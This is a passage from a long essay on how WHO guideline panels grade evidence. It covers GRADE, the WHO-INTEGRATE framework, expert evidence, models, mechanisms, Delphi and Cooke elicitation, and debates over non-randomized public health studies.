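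The panel's discussions also depended heavily on what people valued, what testing would cost and whether health services could provide it. The reviews contained little on these subjects, and one interviewee called them "the least developed areas of the review and the least rigorously done". Members filled the gaps with their own knowledge of how testing worked in their countries. More than two-thirds of the interviewees also noted a shortage of evidence from places other than rich countries and sub-Saharan Africa.

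The panel's ranking of outcomes added to the problem. The panel gave high priority to some outcomes for which the reviewers then found little or no evidence. WHO's staff presented only the priority outcomes at the meeting, so the panel did not discuss the evidence on others. Many members, who had received only brief training, also struggled to read the long, heavily footnoted GRADE tables.

Half of the interviewees blamed GRADE for focusing too narrowly on randomized trials, but the review plans were at least as much to blame. Cost, values and feasibility are all criteria in the framework, and no rule prevented WHO from commissioning proper reviews of them. After the criticism of 2007, WHO had put a lot of effort into systematic evidence about effects, but panels still relied on expert opinion for much of the rest.

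Ingold studied a single guideline, which updated an existing one. She was a WHO staff member, which gave her access to closed meetings but may have made some interviewees more guarded. However, several interviewees had worked on other WHO guidelines and described some of the same problems there.

### Rights, equity and society

In *The WHO-INTEGRATE evidence to decision framework version 1.0*, Rehfuess, Stratil and colleagues (2019) argue that many WHO panels concentrated on benefits and harms and treated the other criteria as a formality. Their source was Norris, a co-author from the GRC's secretariat. They developed the framework to get panels to take those other criteria seriously from the start, and they based it on values that all 194 WHO member states have agreed on.

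The framework has six main criteria:

- how a policy's health benefits compare with its harms
- whether it respects human rights and people find it acceptable
- whether it makes health fairer and avoids discrimination
- its effects on society and the environment
- its costs and its effects on the economy
- whether it is practical and how it affects the health system

A seventh criterion, the quality of the evidence, applies to the other six, whereas the certainty rating in GRADE's framework mainly concerns health effects and costs. GRADE's framework also has no criterion for effects on society and the environment. Under the criterion of human rights and acceptability, a panel also considers how far a policy intrudes on people's lives.

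Rehfuess and colleagues give the example of a tax on soft drinks. A panel that considered only health would look at how much sugar children consumed and how many became obese. With WHO-INTEGRATE, it would also ask whether the tax stigmatized people who could no longer afford the drinks, how manufacturers would change their recipes, and what would happen to farmers. Rehfuess and colleagues stress that the framework is not an algorithm, so the panel has to decide which criteria matter most for its question and what to trade off against what.

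*Advancing the WHO-INTEGRATE Framework as a Tool for Evidence-Informed, Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* reports interviews with nine experts who had worked on WHO guidelines and focus groups with 40 health decision-makers from Brazil, Germany, Nepal and Uganda. Most participants liked the framework's breadth, but some guideline developers doubted that it improved on current practice and worried about its complexity.

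The worry about complexity was justified when WHO used the framework for its 2022 guideline on parenting programmes to prevent child abuse. Movsisyan, Backhaus and colleagues (2024), in *Applying the WHO-INTEGRATE evidence-to-decision framework in the development of WHO guidelines*, report that the panel had too little time to discuss the many sub-criteria and kept nearly all of them. The reviewers then had to deal with about 450 randomized trials and more than 200 qualitative studies. They often did not appraise the evidence on questions other than effectiveness, because they lacked time and established rating tools.

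The panel received much more evidence on acceptability, equity and possible harms than the HIV testing panel had, but it again concentrated on health benefits and harms when deciding how strong to make its recommendations. Members hesitated to make strong recommendations where the evidence was of moderate to low certainty, even if several other criteria favoured the programmes. Movsisyan and colleagues, including Rehfuess, had helped to run the guideline, so they had little reason to exaggerate these problems.

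### Judgement on paper

Neither framework removes expert judgement. Experts decide how large a benefit has to be, whether a cost is acceptable and how much weight each criterion gets. Even with good evidence on every criterion, the panel would still have to decide the weights. The frameworks can make these judgements visible only if the panel records its reasons, which the panel on women's groups did not do.

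Some judgements are also made before the panel meets. For the parenting guideline, the evidence team entered provisional judgements in the tables and WHO staff drafted the recommendations. Panel members could challenge both, but they started from other people's conclusions. A reader of the finished table could not tell which judgements the panel had debated and which it had accepted without debate.

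Even an incomplete record is more useful than what WHO offered before 2007, when readers often could not tell what supported a recommendation. Now a health ministry can disagree with a panel about costs, for example, and still use the panel's evidence on benefits. Publishing the ratings also exposes WHO to criticism. USDA could use the words "low-quality evidence" against the antibiotics guideline because the panel had printed those words beside its recommendations.

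## Can expert judgement, models and mechanisms count as evidence?

Panels often have to answer questions that nobody has studied. Members of the HIV testing panel, for example, drew on their own experience when the reviews contained little about cost or feasibility. In the 2006 series of advice to WHO, Oxman and colleagues advised panels in this position not to count an expert's opinion as evidence, because an opinion is not a kind of study. Panels could use the observations behind the opinion, but only after someone had identified and appraised them.

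Oxman and colleagues define evidence as facts, or claimed facts, that someone uses to support a conclusion. An expert's opinion differs because it already contains the conclusion. The 1979 Canadian hierarchy did not make this distinction and ranked the opinions of respected authorities as the weakest kind of study.

Many guideline writers still treat opinion this way. *Utilization of expert opinion in infectious diseases clinical guidelines* covers 66 guidelines, of which 32 allowed expert opinion. Half of those 32 used grading systems that put opinion on the same level as weak studies, so a reader who sees "level C" can't tell whether it refers to a small study or expert opinion. The label "expert opinion" can also hide better evidence than it suggests. *What does expert opinion in guidelines mean?* examined 69 guidelines that used the term and found that they applied it to 907 of their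 2,390 recommendations, usually without giving a reason. When the guidelines did cite evidence for these recommendations, it most often came from studies of a somewhat different question. Under GRADE, such studies would count as indirect evidence and be rated.

### What experts saw and what they concluded

*Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines* (Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman, 2019) turned the 2006 rule into a procedure. In its example, a surgeon has operated on 100 men with prostate cancer, none of whom died of it. The surgeon's report of those results is expert evidence, while the surgeon's conclusion that the operation works is opinion. Many prostate cancers grow slowly, so some of the men might have lived just as long without surgery, and a panel that hears only the opinion cannot raise this possibility.

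The panel first decides which important questions research cannot easily answer. Before the meeting, it sends experts a form asking what they have observed, such as how many patients they treated and what happened to them. Someone then adds up the answers, appraises them like any other data and gives the panel a summary. The experts declare their interests, and the panel makes the evidence public. Patients can be experts too, particularly on what it is like to live with a treatment.

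Schünemann and colleagues also want panels to agree in advance on when members may introduce new evidence, because a confident anecdote during a meeting can sway a decision before anyone has checked it. But they allow exceptions. For example, a WHO panel on cervical cancer was deciding whether nurses, midwives or doctors should freeze abnormal cells, and had evidence that nurses got better results than doctors. During the meeting, members realized that junior doctors earned less than nurses in some countries, so a strong recommendation for nurses could leave poorer clinics unable to offer the treatment. The members described what they knew about salaries so that the whole panel had the same information and the report could record it.

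### Ten clinicians and 60 patients

In an invented example, a panel wants to know whether an antidote saves people poisoned by a rare industrial chemical. There are no trials. Ten clinicians fill in a form, reporting 60 patients in total. Of the 40 who received the antidote, 30 survived (75%), compared with 10 of the 20 who did not receive it (50%).

The difference is 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 point lower to 51 points higher, so the antidote could save anywhere from none to about half of all patients.

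Memory is a bigger problem. If each clinician had forgotten just two patients who died despite the antidote, 30 of the 60 patients who received it would have survived. Survival would then be 50% in both groups, with no apparent benefit. Two clinicians may also have reported the same patient, and doctors may have saved the antidote for people who seemed likely to live.

Under GRADE, this non-randomized evidence starts at low certainty, and reviewers would lower it to very low because of risk of bias and imprecision. It might be rated low if it came from hospital records instead of memories and covered several times as many patients. For a rating above low, the records would need to show a far larger effect, such as 5 deaths per 100 patients with the antidote and 50 without it.

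Schünemann and colleagues collected expert evidence in this way for a real guideline on catastrophic antiphospholipid syndrome, a rare clotting disorder, and also rated it very low for the same two reasons. They still thought collecting it was worthwhile, because each doctor had been deciding on treatment from memories of far fewer patients, and those memories were at least as fallible. Formally collecting experts' observations takes time, though, and could make the observations look more reliable than they are. The team expects panels to give them less weight after seeing how little supports them, but it had tried the forms in only a few guidelines.

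Other methodologists would not give the ten clinicians' data a certainty rating. *The Semmelweis Framework* (Nagavci, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) sorts recommendations into four classes by the kind of evidence behind them. The fourth class covers recommendations based on clinical experience, case reports, case series and reasoning from mechanisms. A panel with nothing better may only advise doctors to "consider" a treatment, and must label the advice "based on expert judgement".

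This would prevent a panel from making a strong recommendation based on ten people's memories, which GRADE permits when a patient's life is in danger. But the panel also could not strongly recommend the antidote even if it cost little, did no harm and was the only treatment that might work. Nagavci and colleagues refined their classes on 30 published recommendations and have not yet measured whether different users assign the same class. Their labels do address a common practice, since 42% of the guideline organizations that use GRADE, by their count, still rely on expert opinion when evidence is scarce, although GRADE has no category for expert opinion.

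### When the evidence comes from a model

A health ministry may want to know how many cancers a vaccine will prevent over 40 years, but it cannot wait that long to find out. A mathematical model can estimate the answer by combining data and assumptions in equations. Models of epidemics can have dozens of equations, but other models are very simple. *GRADE Guidelines 30* (2021), by Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues, counts even multiplying a baseline risk by a relative effect as a model, the calculation that gave 20 fewer cases per 1,000 in the earlier heart attack example.

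WHO panels used models for years without an agreed way to judge them. Egger, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Developing WHO guidelines*, found references to modelling studies in 42 of the 185 guidelines the GRC approved between 2007 and 2015, but the panels had rarely appraised those studies formally. According to *Use of mathematical modelling in WHO guidelines*, panels seldom explained why they relied on a particular model. WHO did not publish enough detail about the new models it commissioned for readers to assess their assumptions.

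Brozek and colleagues advise a panel to begin by describing the ideal model for its question, including the population, the options, the outcomes and how these affect each other. Doing this first makes it less likely that the available data will dictate the design. The panel then has three options:

- **Build a new model.** This is usually best in principle, but it takes money, time, skill and a good understanding of the problem.
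- **Use or adapt an existing one.** The panel needs access to the original, which may be a company's property or too poorly documented to change.
- **Use several.** This makes sense when nobody knows enough to say which model is best.

Reviewers then grade the evidence for each input in the normal way and vary the inputs to see which ones change the result. The result can be no more certain than the least certain input that matters. Suppose a vaccine model uses high-certainty trial data on protection, low-certainty data on how often people of different ages meet, and a very low-certainty estimate of how long immunity lasts. If the number of cases prevented over five years depends heavily on how often people meet but hardly changes with the duration of immunity, reviewers can ignore the duration, but the rating can be no higher than low. Over 40 years, the duration would probably matter a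 great deal, and the same model would then give a very low-certainty result.

A model with good inputs can still have wrong equations, so reviewers judge the credibility of the model itself, including its structure and whether it correctly predicts data that the modellers did not use to build it. They also consider indirectness, inconsistency, imprecision and publication bias. Judging credibility is the least developed step. Participants in the workshop behind *GRADE Guidelines 30* agreed that most fields still needed proper tools for it, and some reviewers have made their own. For example, *Economic evaluation of physical activity mass media campaigns across the globe* rates economic models as poor, fair or good in five areas and converts the results into a GRADE-style grade.

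Guideline writers also disagree about where a model's certainty rating should start. In *Benefits and harms of annual, biennial, or triennial breast cancer mammography screening*, reviewers started from the lowest certainty among the main inputs, so a model could start at high if all its main inputs were rated high. After a WHO workshop in 2016, Egger and colleagues proposed starting every modelling study at low and then moving the rating up or down. The first approach suits a simple multiplication, where errors are likely to come only from the inputs. Starting at low seems safer for a new epidemic, when modellers are partly guessing at how the disease spreads.

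Comparing several models can reveal where such guesses matter. Egger and colleagues describe a comparison of models of HIV treatment, which makes patients less likely to infect others. All the models predicted that treating many more people could substantially reduce new infections. Their predictions were broadly similar for the first years but diverged later. Long-term benefits were smaller in models that allowed for drug resistance or for differences in people's sexual behaviour. Agreement between models provides less support if they share the same assumptions, and Brozek and colleagues warn against counting a model more than once when different teams have used it.

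More recently, WHO has questioned whether to rate models at all. Its *Guidance for using modelling for immunization decision-making* (2025), written for national vaccine advisers and programme managers, concludes that users often cannot rate the certainty of model results as they would for observed data, because models estimate what would happen in hypothetical scenarios. If a country vaccinates its children, for example, nobody can observe how many would have fallen ill without the vaccine. WHO tells advisers to judge a model mainly by whether it suits their question, and to read its results alongside other evidence, practical constraints and ethics.

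The two positions are fairly close. A ministry using a trial must also make assumptions, though usually fewer, to predict what will happen in another place and year. Part of a model's forecast can often be checked, such as the number of cases among vaccinated children five years later. A rating is most useful where such a check is possible. For a scenario that will never happen, a ministry would learn more from a list of the assumptions that drive the result than from a rating of "low".

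### Does it matter how a treatment works?

A mechanism is the chain of steps by which a cause produces its effect. Doctors reasoned from mechanisms long before they ran trials, and evidence-based medicine arose partly as a reaction against that kind of reasoning.

After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress extra beats, so doctors prescribed them expecting them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs had already reduced. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats as expected, but they probably also set off other, fatal rhythms.

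The mechanism was a good guide to treating cholera. Cholera kills by draining the body of water and salt, and patients who drink salty water mostly fail to absorb it. In the 1960s physiologists worked out that the gut takes up sodium together with glucose, that water follows, and that cholera leaves this process intact. Adding sugar to the salty water should therefore work, and small clinical studies soon found that it did. In 1971, when a camp for refugees from the war in Bangladesh ran short of intravenous fluid, doctors gave patients the drink instead. The death rate fell from about 30% to under 4%. The mechanism also gave doctors a reason to expect the drink to help with other kinds of diarrhoea, and WHO later promoted it for those too.

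GRADE uses mechanisms mainly to judge whether results from one group apply to another. A reviewer deciding whether results in adults apply to children, or results in animals to people, asks whether the relevant biology is the same, and lowers the rating for indirectness if it probably is not. The mechanism does not normally count as separate support for the effect. However, Brozek and colleagues list mechanisms as a "stream" of evidence in their own right, next to animal and human studies. Oxman and colleagues also noted in 2006 that advice on a new disease such as SARS may have to rely on laboratory and animal studies because there are only a few case reports on humans.

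Some philosophers of medicine want mechanisms to play a larger part. In 2007 Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing a cause normally takes evidence both that the cause and effect are correlated and that a mechanism links them. A correlation alone might be due to confounding, and a mechanism alone might be too weak to matter, or another mechanism might cancel it out. Williamson and others later formed the group EBM+, which has published procedures for searching for evidence of a mechanism, rating it, and combining that rating with a rating of the evidence for a correlation.

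Jeremy Howick, a philosopher who has worked on evidence hierarchies, takes a middle position. He thinks good controlled trials can establish that a treatment works even if nobody knows how. But he would accept reasoning from a mechanism as evidence if researchers know all the important steps and have considered how they might interact.

The heart drugs are a difficult case for anyone who wants to give mechanisms more weight, because the theory behind them looked well supported in the 1980s. EBM+ can reply that researchers had good evidence that the drugs suppressed extra beats but little evidence that fewer extra beats meant fewer deaths, and that a proper appraisal would have exposed this gap. That is a fair reply, though the gap is easier to find once a trial has shown where to look. With cholera, doctors tested the whole causal chain in patients within a few years, and survival improved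 so much that confounding could hardly explain it.

The case for EBM+ is strongest when good trials are impossible and the mechanism belongs to a well-tested science, such as aerosol physics, which became part of the dispute over how COVID-19 spreads. Where large trials exist, rating the mechanism would seldom change the conclusion.

### Asking experts for numbers

Experts use the form in the antidote example to report what they have seen. In formal elicitation, they instead give their judgement, usually as a number with a range, and the answers are collected and combined in ways meant to improve accuracy.

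In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately and anonymously. An organizer shows them a summary of the group's answers, often with reasons, and they can revise their own over two or more rounds. This keeps senior or forceful members from dominating, which was a problem in WHO's meetings before 2007. In Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review of experiments on the method, Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of individual answers in 12 comparisons and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons and less accurate in one, again with two ties. But many of the experiments had students answer almanac questions, so the results are weak evidence about specialists judging a new disease. A Delphi panel can also converge because members move towards the majority,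 even if the majority is wrong.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician and risk analyst, developed a method that tests the experts first. Besides the real questions, each expert answers some "seed" questions from the same field, to which the analyst knows the answers. For each, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert's results should look roughly like the second column of this invented example:

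| Where the true answer fell | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the range | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| In the lower half of the range | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| In the upper half of the range | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Above the range | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. Expert A scores about 0.97. Expert B, whose ranges missed the truth ten times instead of two, scores about 0.0001. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that experts can't gain weight by giving uselessly wide ones. The product is the expert's weight in the combined answer. Experts who score below a cut-off get no weight, so Expert B could get none even if more eminent than Expert A.

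Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 projects from 2006 to 2015, using some seed questions to set the weights and others to check the result. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 26 of the 33 projects. Of the 320 experts, 227 had calibration scores below 0.05, so most were far too sure of themselves or consistently off in one direction. However, Cooke was testing his own method, and an earlier analysis by Robert Clemen had found no clear advantage over equal weights. The results also apply only to seed questions, because the true answers to the real questions were mostly unknown.

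A WHO project used Cooke's method to estimate how much of the world's diarrhoeal and other disease comes from contaminated food and how much from water, animals or other people. It asked 72 experts seed questions and weighted their estimates by how well they answered. The method is less suited to questions with no close precedent, because an expert who is well calibrated about last year's infections may not be well calibrated about a technology or disease that does not exist yet. Forecasts in AI reports have the same problem.

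Neither Cooke's method nor Delphi turns opinion into evidence in Oxman's sense, since the expert may never say what observations a number is based on. Cooke's method partly makes up for this by recording how often the same expert has been right about similar things. Delphi produces only agreement, which Nagavci and colleagues warn guideline writers not to present as a kind of evidence.

### What others need to see

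If a panel publishes only the number or verdict it reached through expert judgement, a model or reasoning about mechanisms, readers may have to take it on trust.

| Route | What a reader needs in order to check it |
|---|---|
| Expert evidence | The form, who received it and who replied, each expert's counts and interests, and whether the counts came from records or memory |
| Model | The equations or code, the source and certainty of each input, results under other plausible assumptions, and a comparison with data the modellers had not used |
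| Mechanism | The studies behind each step, and the results of a search for anything that could block or reverse the effect |
| Delphi | How the organizers chose the experts, the exact questions, and the answers and reasons from each round, including those of dissenters |
| Cooke's method | The seed questions and true answers, each expert's ranges and weight, and the result with equal weights |

Some judgements are easier to check than others. Another team can go back to hospital records or rerun a model with different inputs. Readers of a Delphi study can confirm that the organizers followed the procedure, but they have to wait for the outcome to learn whether the experts were right.

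## Does GRADE undervalue non-randomized evidence in public health?

In March 2006 Scotland banned smoking in enclosed public places. Jill Pell and colleagues counted hospital admissions for heart attacks and similar emergencies, and found 17% fewer in the ten months they studied after the ban than in the same months a year earlier. In England, which had no ban yet, admissions fell by 4%. Researchers could not have randomly assigned Scots to live under the law, so this evidence starts at low certainty under GRADE's usual method. The effect, a relative risk of about 0.83, is also too small to raise the rating.

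Much of the evidence in public health comes from non-randomized studies. Critics argue that GRADE makes well-supported policies look doubtful, and some object to ranking studies by design at all.

### Policies that nobody can randomize

*Current experience with applying the GRADE approach to public health interventions* (Rehfuess and Akl, 2013) reports interviews with 15 people or groups who had used GRADE on public health topics, mostly at WHO, and three organizations that had decided against it. Trials are often impractical in public health because, for example, a tobacco tax covers a whole country and some policies take years to affect health. One interviewee described a triple disadvantage: researchers seldom evaluate policies that are hard to test in trials, reviewers often search only for trials, and GRADE then gives all other evidence a low starting rating.

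Interviewees also feared that politicians would use the words "low quality" to justify doing nothing. US officials later used almost those words against WHO's guideline on farm antibiotics.

GRADE's defenders reply that a certainty rating does not determine whether to act. Hilton Boon, Thomson and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in applying the GRADE approach in public health guidelines*, point out that GRADE allows some strong recommendations based on weak evidence. Governments also act on weak evidence, and in 2016 the United Nations called for unconditional cash payments to become the default form of disaster relief. A Cochrane review had found no high-quality evidence for such payments, and all its studies dealt with droughts, which build up slowly enough for aid agencies to prepare. The policy was still plausible because cash can be handed out quickly.

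This reply is correct about the method, but it doesn't remove the political problem. A minister who wants to avoid a fight with tobacco companies can still quote the rating. GRADE's developers now prefer "conditional" to "weak" as a label for recommendations, which helps a little.

Most of the GRADE users Rehfuess and Akl interviewed thought the grades they had reached were appropriate, and said using GRADE had helped them see limitations they had missed. This counts against the claim that GRADE routinely underrates public health evidence. But members of the GRADE Working Group and WHO's Guidelines Review Committee had suggested many of the interviewees, and both researchers belonged to the Working Group.

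Two of the three organizations that had refused GRADE were well known for their public health advice. One was England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which wanted more flexibility in using observational and qualitative studies. But according to *Use of the GRADE approach in health policymaking and evaluation*, NICE has included GRADE in its guideline manual since 2014, for both public health and clinical topics.

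The other was the Community Guide, a US programme that reviews measures for whole populations. Randy Elder, who worked on it, argued that GRADE undervalues the best non-randomized designs, particularly when there are many studies whose errors probably point in different directions. Suppose ten studies of a tax each miss the true effect by about 20 percentage points, some too high and some too low. If the errors are unrelated, the average of the ten will typically miss by only about 6 points (20 divided by the square root of 10). But if all ten also share a bias of 10 points, averaging more studies with the same bias won't reduce it.

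Elder's argument therefore depends on the studies not sharing a bias. Interviewees made the related proposal that reviewers should raise the rating when studies in different places and with different designs agree. This is reasonable in principle, because different designs are less likely to share a flaw. The history of hormone replacement therapy shows why GRADE's developers have been cautious.

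### Seven more cases of heart disease per 10,000 women

The Nurses' Health Study, one of the largest observational studies of hormone therapy, found that women taking hormones had a 39% lower risk of coronary heart disease than women who had never taken them. Other observational studies mostly agreed. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative published a trial of oestrogen plus progestin in 16,608 women. Each year, 37 in every 10,000 women taking the hormones developed coronary heart disease, compared with 30 in every 10,000 taking a placebo. The trial estimated that the hormones raised the risk by 29%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 63%. A second trial, of oestrogen alone, found no clear effect.

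In study after study, women who chose hormones tended to be richer and healthier than women who did not, so the studies' agreement made the finding look more secure than it was.

But confounding was only part of the explanation. Miguel Hernán and colleagues (2008) reanalysed the nurses' data as if they came from a trial, by comparing women who had just started taking hormones with women who had not. The earlier analysis had included many long-term users, so it tended to miss women who became ill soon after starting. In the new analysis the hazard ratio, which compares the rates of disease in the two groups, was 0.96 over the whole follow-up and 1.42 in the first two years. Both confidence intervals included 1, but the large benefit found in the earlier analysis no longer appeared.

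This supports the critics who want GRADE to distinguish more sharply between good and bad observational research. But Hernán's team did the reanalysis six years after the trial had shown a problem with the original result. A WHO panel meeting in 2001 would have had only that original result.

Hormone therapy was not an isolated case. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* cites work by John Ioannidis (2005), who followed up 45 highly cited studies that had claimed a treatment worked. Later research contradicted seven and found smaller effects in another seven. This happened to five of the six non-randomized studies and nine of the 39 trials. Six studies is a small sample, and highly cited studies are more likely than others to have exaggerated results. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* lists 396 medical practices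 that trials overturned, but some of them had rested on theory or habit, so the count does not measure how often observational studies mislead.

### How far do trials and observational studies agree?

Famous failures cannot show how the two kinds of study compare in general, so researchers have collected questions that both kinds have addressed and divided one estimate by the other. A ratio of 1 means perfect agreement. Anglemyer and colleagues (2014) did this for Cochrane, and Toews and colleagues (2024) updated the work. Schwingshackl and colleagues (2021) looked only at diet. Hemkens and colleagues (2016) compared studies of deaths that used routine health records with trials published afterwards.

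| Comparison | What it covered | Average ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anglemyer and colleagues | 14 earlier reviews of health care | 1.08 (0.96 to 1.22) |
| Toews and colleagues | 34 earlier reviews of health care | 1.08 (1.01 to 1.15) |
| Schwingshackl and colleagues | Diet and disease | 1.09 (1.04 to 1.14) |
| Hemkens and colleagues | 16 treatments studied in routine records before the trials | 1.31 (1.03 to 1.65) |

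The average difference in the first three results is under 10%, which is encouraging for observational research, but an average can hide large errors in both directions. Schwingshackl and colleagues also calculated where the ratio for a new question would probably fall, and got a range from 0.81 to 1.46. If the same range applied to smoking bans, an observed relative risk of 0.83 could correspond to a trial result from about 0.67 to 1.21, or from a third fewer heart attacks to a fifth more. The range for diet may be a poor guide to bans, but it shows that a small average difference offers little reassurance to someone deciding about one policy.

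The fourth result is the least favourable to non-randomized evidence. It is also in one respect the fairest test, because the researchers using routine records could not have known what the trials would find. Their studies made treatments look about 31% better than the trials did, and in five of the 16 cases the trials found an effect in the opposite direction.

Randomized and observational studies agree more closely when they address the same question. Shirley Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using US insurance records. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.82 overall, 0.93 where the records allowed a close copy of the trial, and 0.53 elsewhere, although the team made this split after seeing the results. Some of the apparent failure of observational studies therefore comes from differences in patients, doses or timing, which GRADE would treat as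 indirectness.

These comparisons justify some extra caution about non-randomized evidence, particularly in public health, where real effects are often modest. A bias of 10% hardly matters if a treatment halves deaths, but it could account for more than half of a 17% fall in admissions. The comparisons do not justify treating all observational studies alike, and they include few laws or taxes, because a policy that can't be randomized has no trial to compare with.

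Michelle Sims and colleagues later estimated that emergency admissions for heart attacks fell by 2.4% after England introduced its own smoking ban in 2007, a much smaller drop than in Scotland. A panel could be fairly confident that bans prevent some heart attacks but still have little idea how many.

### The parachute argument

Gordon Smith and Pell, who later led the Scottish study, published a mock systematic review of parachutes in 2003. They found no randomized trials and suggested that the most radical advocates of evidence-based medicine take part in one, as *Clinical Animal Behaviour* recounts. Doctors have cited the review ever since to argue that some things obviously work.

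Some interventions work so obviously that they don't need a randomized trial, and GRADE already allows for them by raising the rating for very large effects. The parachute joke is less useful as a defence of ordinary medical practice. Michael Hayes and colleagues (2018) searched the articles that cited the parachute paper and found 35 practices that authors had compared to parachutes. Researchers had run or started trials of 22 of these, and only six had shown a statistically significant benefit.

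A few treatments have effects closer in size to a parachute's. Dostarlimab, a cancer drug, eliminated all detectable tumour in each of the first 12 patients treated for a particular kind of rectal cancer. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* uses this case to discuss when results are so impressive that a trial is unnecessary, and notes that trials are most useful where effects are modest. Most public health measures, such as taxes on soft drinks, have modest effects, so the parachute analogy does little to support the claim that observational studies of them should count for more.

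In 2018 another team ran a parachute trial. They asked 92 people to jump from an aircraft with or without a parachute, and 23 agreed. Those 23 jumped from an aircraft parked on the ground, so the two groups had the same rate of serious injury. Anyone who would have needed a parachute had declined to take part, so the result did not apply to them, even though the trial was randomized. Philosophers have made a similar criticism of trials in general.

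### It worked there. Will it work here?

Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, argues that a good trial establishes only that a policy worked for the people in the trial. To conclude that it will work elsewhere, a government needs to know what other conditions the policy depends on. In an example she gives with Jeremy Hardie, a large randomized trial in Tennessee found that young children learned more in classes of 13 to 17 than in classes of 22 to 25. California then cut class sizes statewide in 1996. The Tennessee schools had enough rooms and qualified teachers, but California had to find thousands of both at once, and evaluators could not clearly show that smaller classes had raised test scores.

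Reviewers using GRADE can lower a rating for indirectness when they doubt that a result will transfer to another setting. This only partly solves the problem, because a ministry also needs to know what the policy depends on. That requires knowledge of local staff, budgets and habits, which may come from surveys, interviews or routine statistics.

Cartwright's point applies equally to observational studies. For example, the Scottish result differed from England's. Her argument is a reason to collect more kinds of evidence about a setting, but not to trust a non-randomized estimate of the effect more than a randomized one.

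WHO has taken up part of this criticism. In a handbook chapter on complexity, it asks guideline writers to find out when, why and in what circumstances an intervention works. They start by drawing a logic model, a diagram of how the intervention is supposed to work and what else could change along the way. For a levy on sugary drinks, the diagram would show that manufacturers might change their recipes. Writers also have to state which local conditions they considered, so that countries can judge whether their own differ.

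### Different questions need different studies

Mark Petticrew and Helen Roberts (2003) objected that a single hierarchy ranks studies without regard to the question the reader wants answered. A trial is well suited to finding out whether a parenting class reduces injuries, but interviews and surveys are better for finding out why parents stop attending, whether they find the class insulting, or whether it addresses a problem they care about. Petticrew and Roberts proposed replacing the hierarchy with a table that matches types of question to suitable types of study.

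Australia's main health research body had run into the same difficulty with the four-level evidence hierarchy it promoted in 1999. The hierarchy ranked studies of treatments by how well they excluded bias, and it did not suit other clinical questions. *Extending an evidence hierarchy to include topics other than treatment* (Merlin, Weston and Tooher, 2009) describes how a working party revised it.

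The criticism applies more to the old hierarchies than to GRADE, which rates evidence about effects and leaves other questions to other methods. WHO has since adopted several of these methods. It added a handbook chapter on qualitative research, and its chapter on complexity recommends GRADE-CERQual for rating findings from interviews and observation. Reviewers using GRADE-CERQual consider how sound the studies' methods were, how closely the finding fits the data, how much data there is, and how relevant the studies are to the question. They rate their confidence in the finding on GRADE's four levels, but do not lower the rating because an interview study lacks a control group.

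WHO's panels now often use qualitative research, but it is hard to see what difference it makes. *Use of qualitative research in World Health Organisation guidelines* (Taylor, Garner and colleagues, 2024) examined 29 WHO guidelines from 2020 to 2022. Eighteen used such research to inform their recommendations, and eight of those also used it to set the scope. None explained how the panel had weighed it against the other evidence, and only one reported having an expert in qualitative methods on the panel. WHO has met Petticrew and Roberts's objection more fully in its handbook than in its guidelines.

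### Why should trials be at the top?

Jacob Stegenga, another philosopher, rejects evidence hierarchies. In *Down with the Hierarchies* (2014), he argues that how much we can learn from a study depends on many features, including its size, its measurements and how many participants dropped out. A strict hierarchy ranks studies by one feature alone, so a badly run trial outranks an excellent cohort study. If reviewers may correct for this, as they can in GRADE, the final rating depends on their judgement, and the initial ranking needs a separate justification.

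Official bodies seldom explain why they rank some kinds of evidence above others. *Epistemological Tensions in the EU HTA Joint Clinical Assessment* makes this complaint about the European Union's joint assessments of new health technologies. The EU's guidance ranks trials highest and recommends ignoring weaker sources where stronger ones exist, but it does not explain the ranking.

Only randomization protects against unmeasured confounding, and the comparison by Hemkens and colleagues suggests that this matters in practice. This supports a presumption in favour of trials, which is roughly what GRADE's starting levels express, but it does not show that trials should start exactly two levels higher on a four-level scale. GRADE's developers chose the two-level gap by agreement, and nobody has derived it from data on how far observational estimates tend to miss the true effect.

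Stegenga offers only limited support to critics who want observational studies rated higher. In *Medical Nihilism* (2018), he argues that researchers can skew trials too, through their choice of outcomes and analyses, and that people should have less confidence in most medical treatments. Applying his argument would lower the rating of trials but would not change the rating of the smoking ban.

### Programmes with many parts

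In 2016 Susan Norris, then in the GRC's secretariat, and Lisa Bero published a critique of GRADE subtitled *Time to Evolve?* They argued that a method designed for clinical treatments fits complex interventions poorly. A school health programme may combine lessons, new menus and a playground, and each school will run it differently. Results then vary because of these differences, but under GRADE that variation can lower the rating of the evidence.

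Users had reported the same problem to Rehfuess and Akl, along with another. Reviewers who treat the programme as a whole have to combine dissimilar studies, while those who pick out one component may miss how the parts work together. Small effects are also hard to judge. One fewer case per 10,000 people matters little to a single patient, but it would mean 5,000 fewer cases in a country of 50 million.

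Some teams have coped with these problems. *Using GRADE methodology for the development of public health guidelines* reports that a WHO team successfully applied GRADE to HIV prevention services for men who have sex with men and transgender people. Three of its authors belonged to the GRADE Working Group, so they were better placed than most to make it work.

Norris and Rehfuess both contributed to WHO's chapter on complexity, which changes how reviewers should apply GRADE in several ways:

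- They may ask only whether an effect exists, instead of whether it exceeds a particular size. Results that all point the same way then don't count as inconsistent, even if some are much larger.
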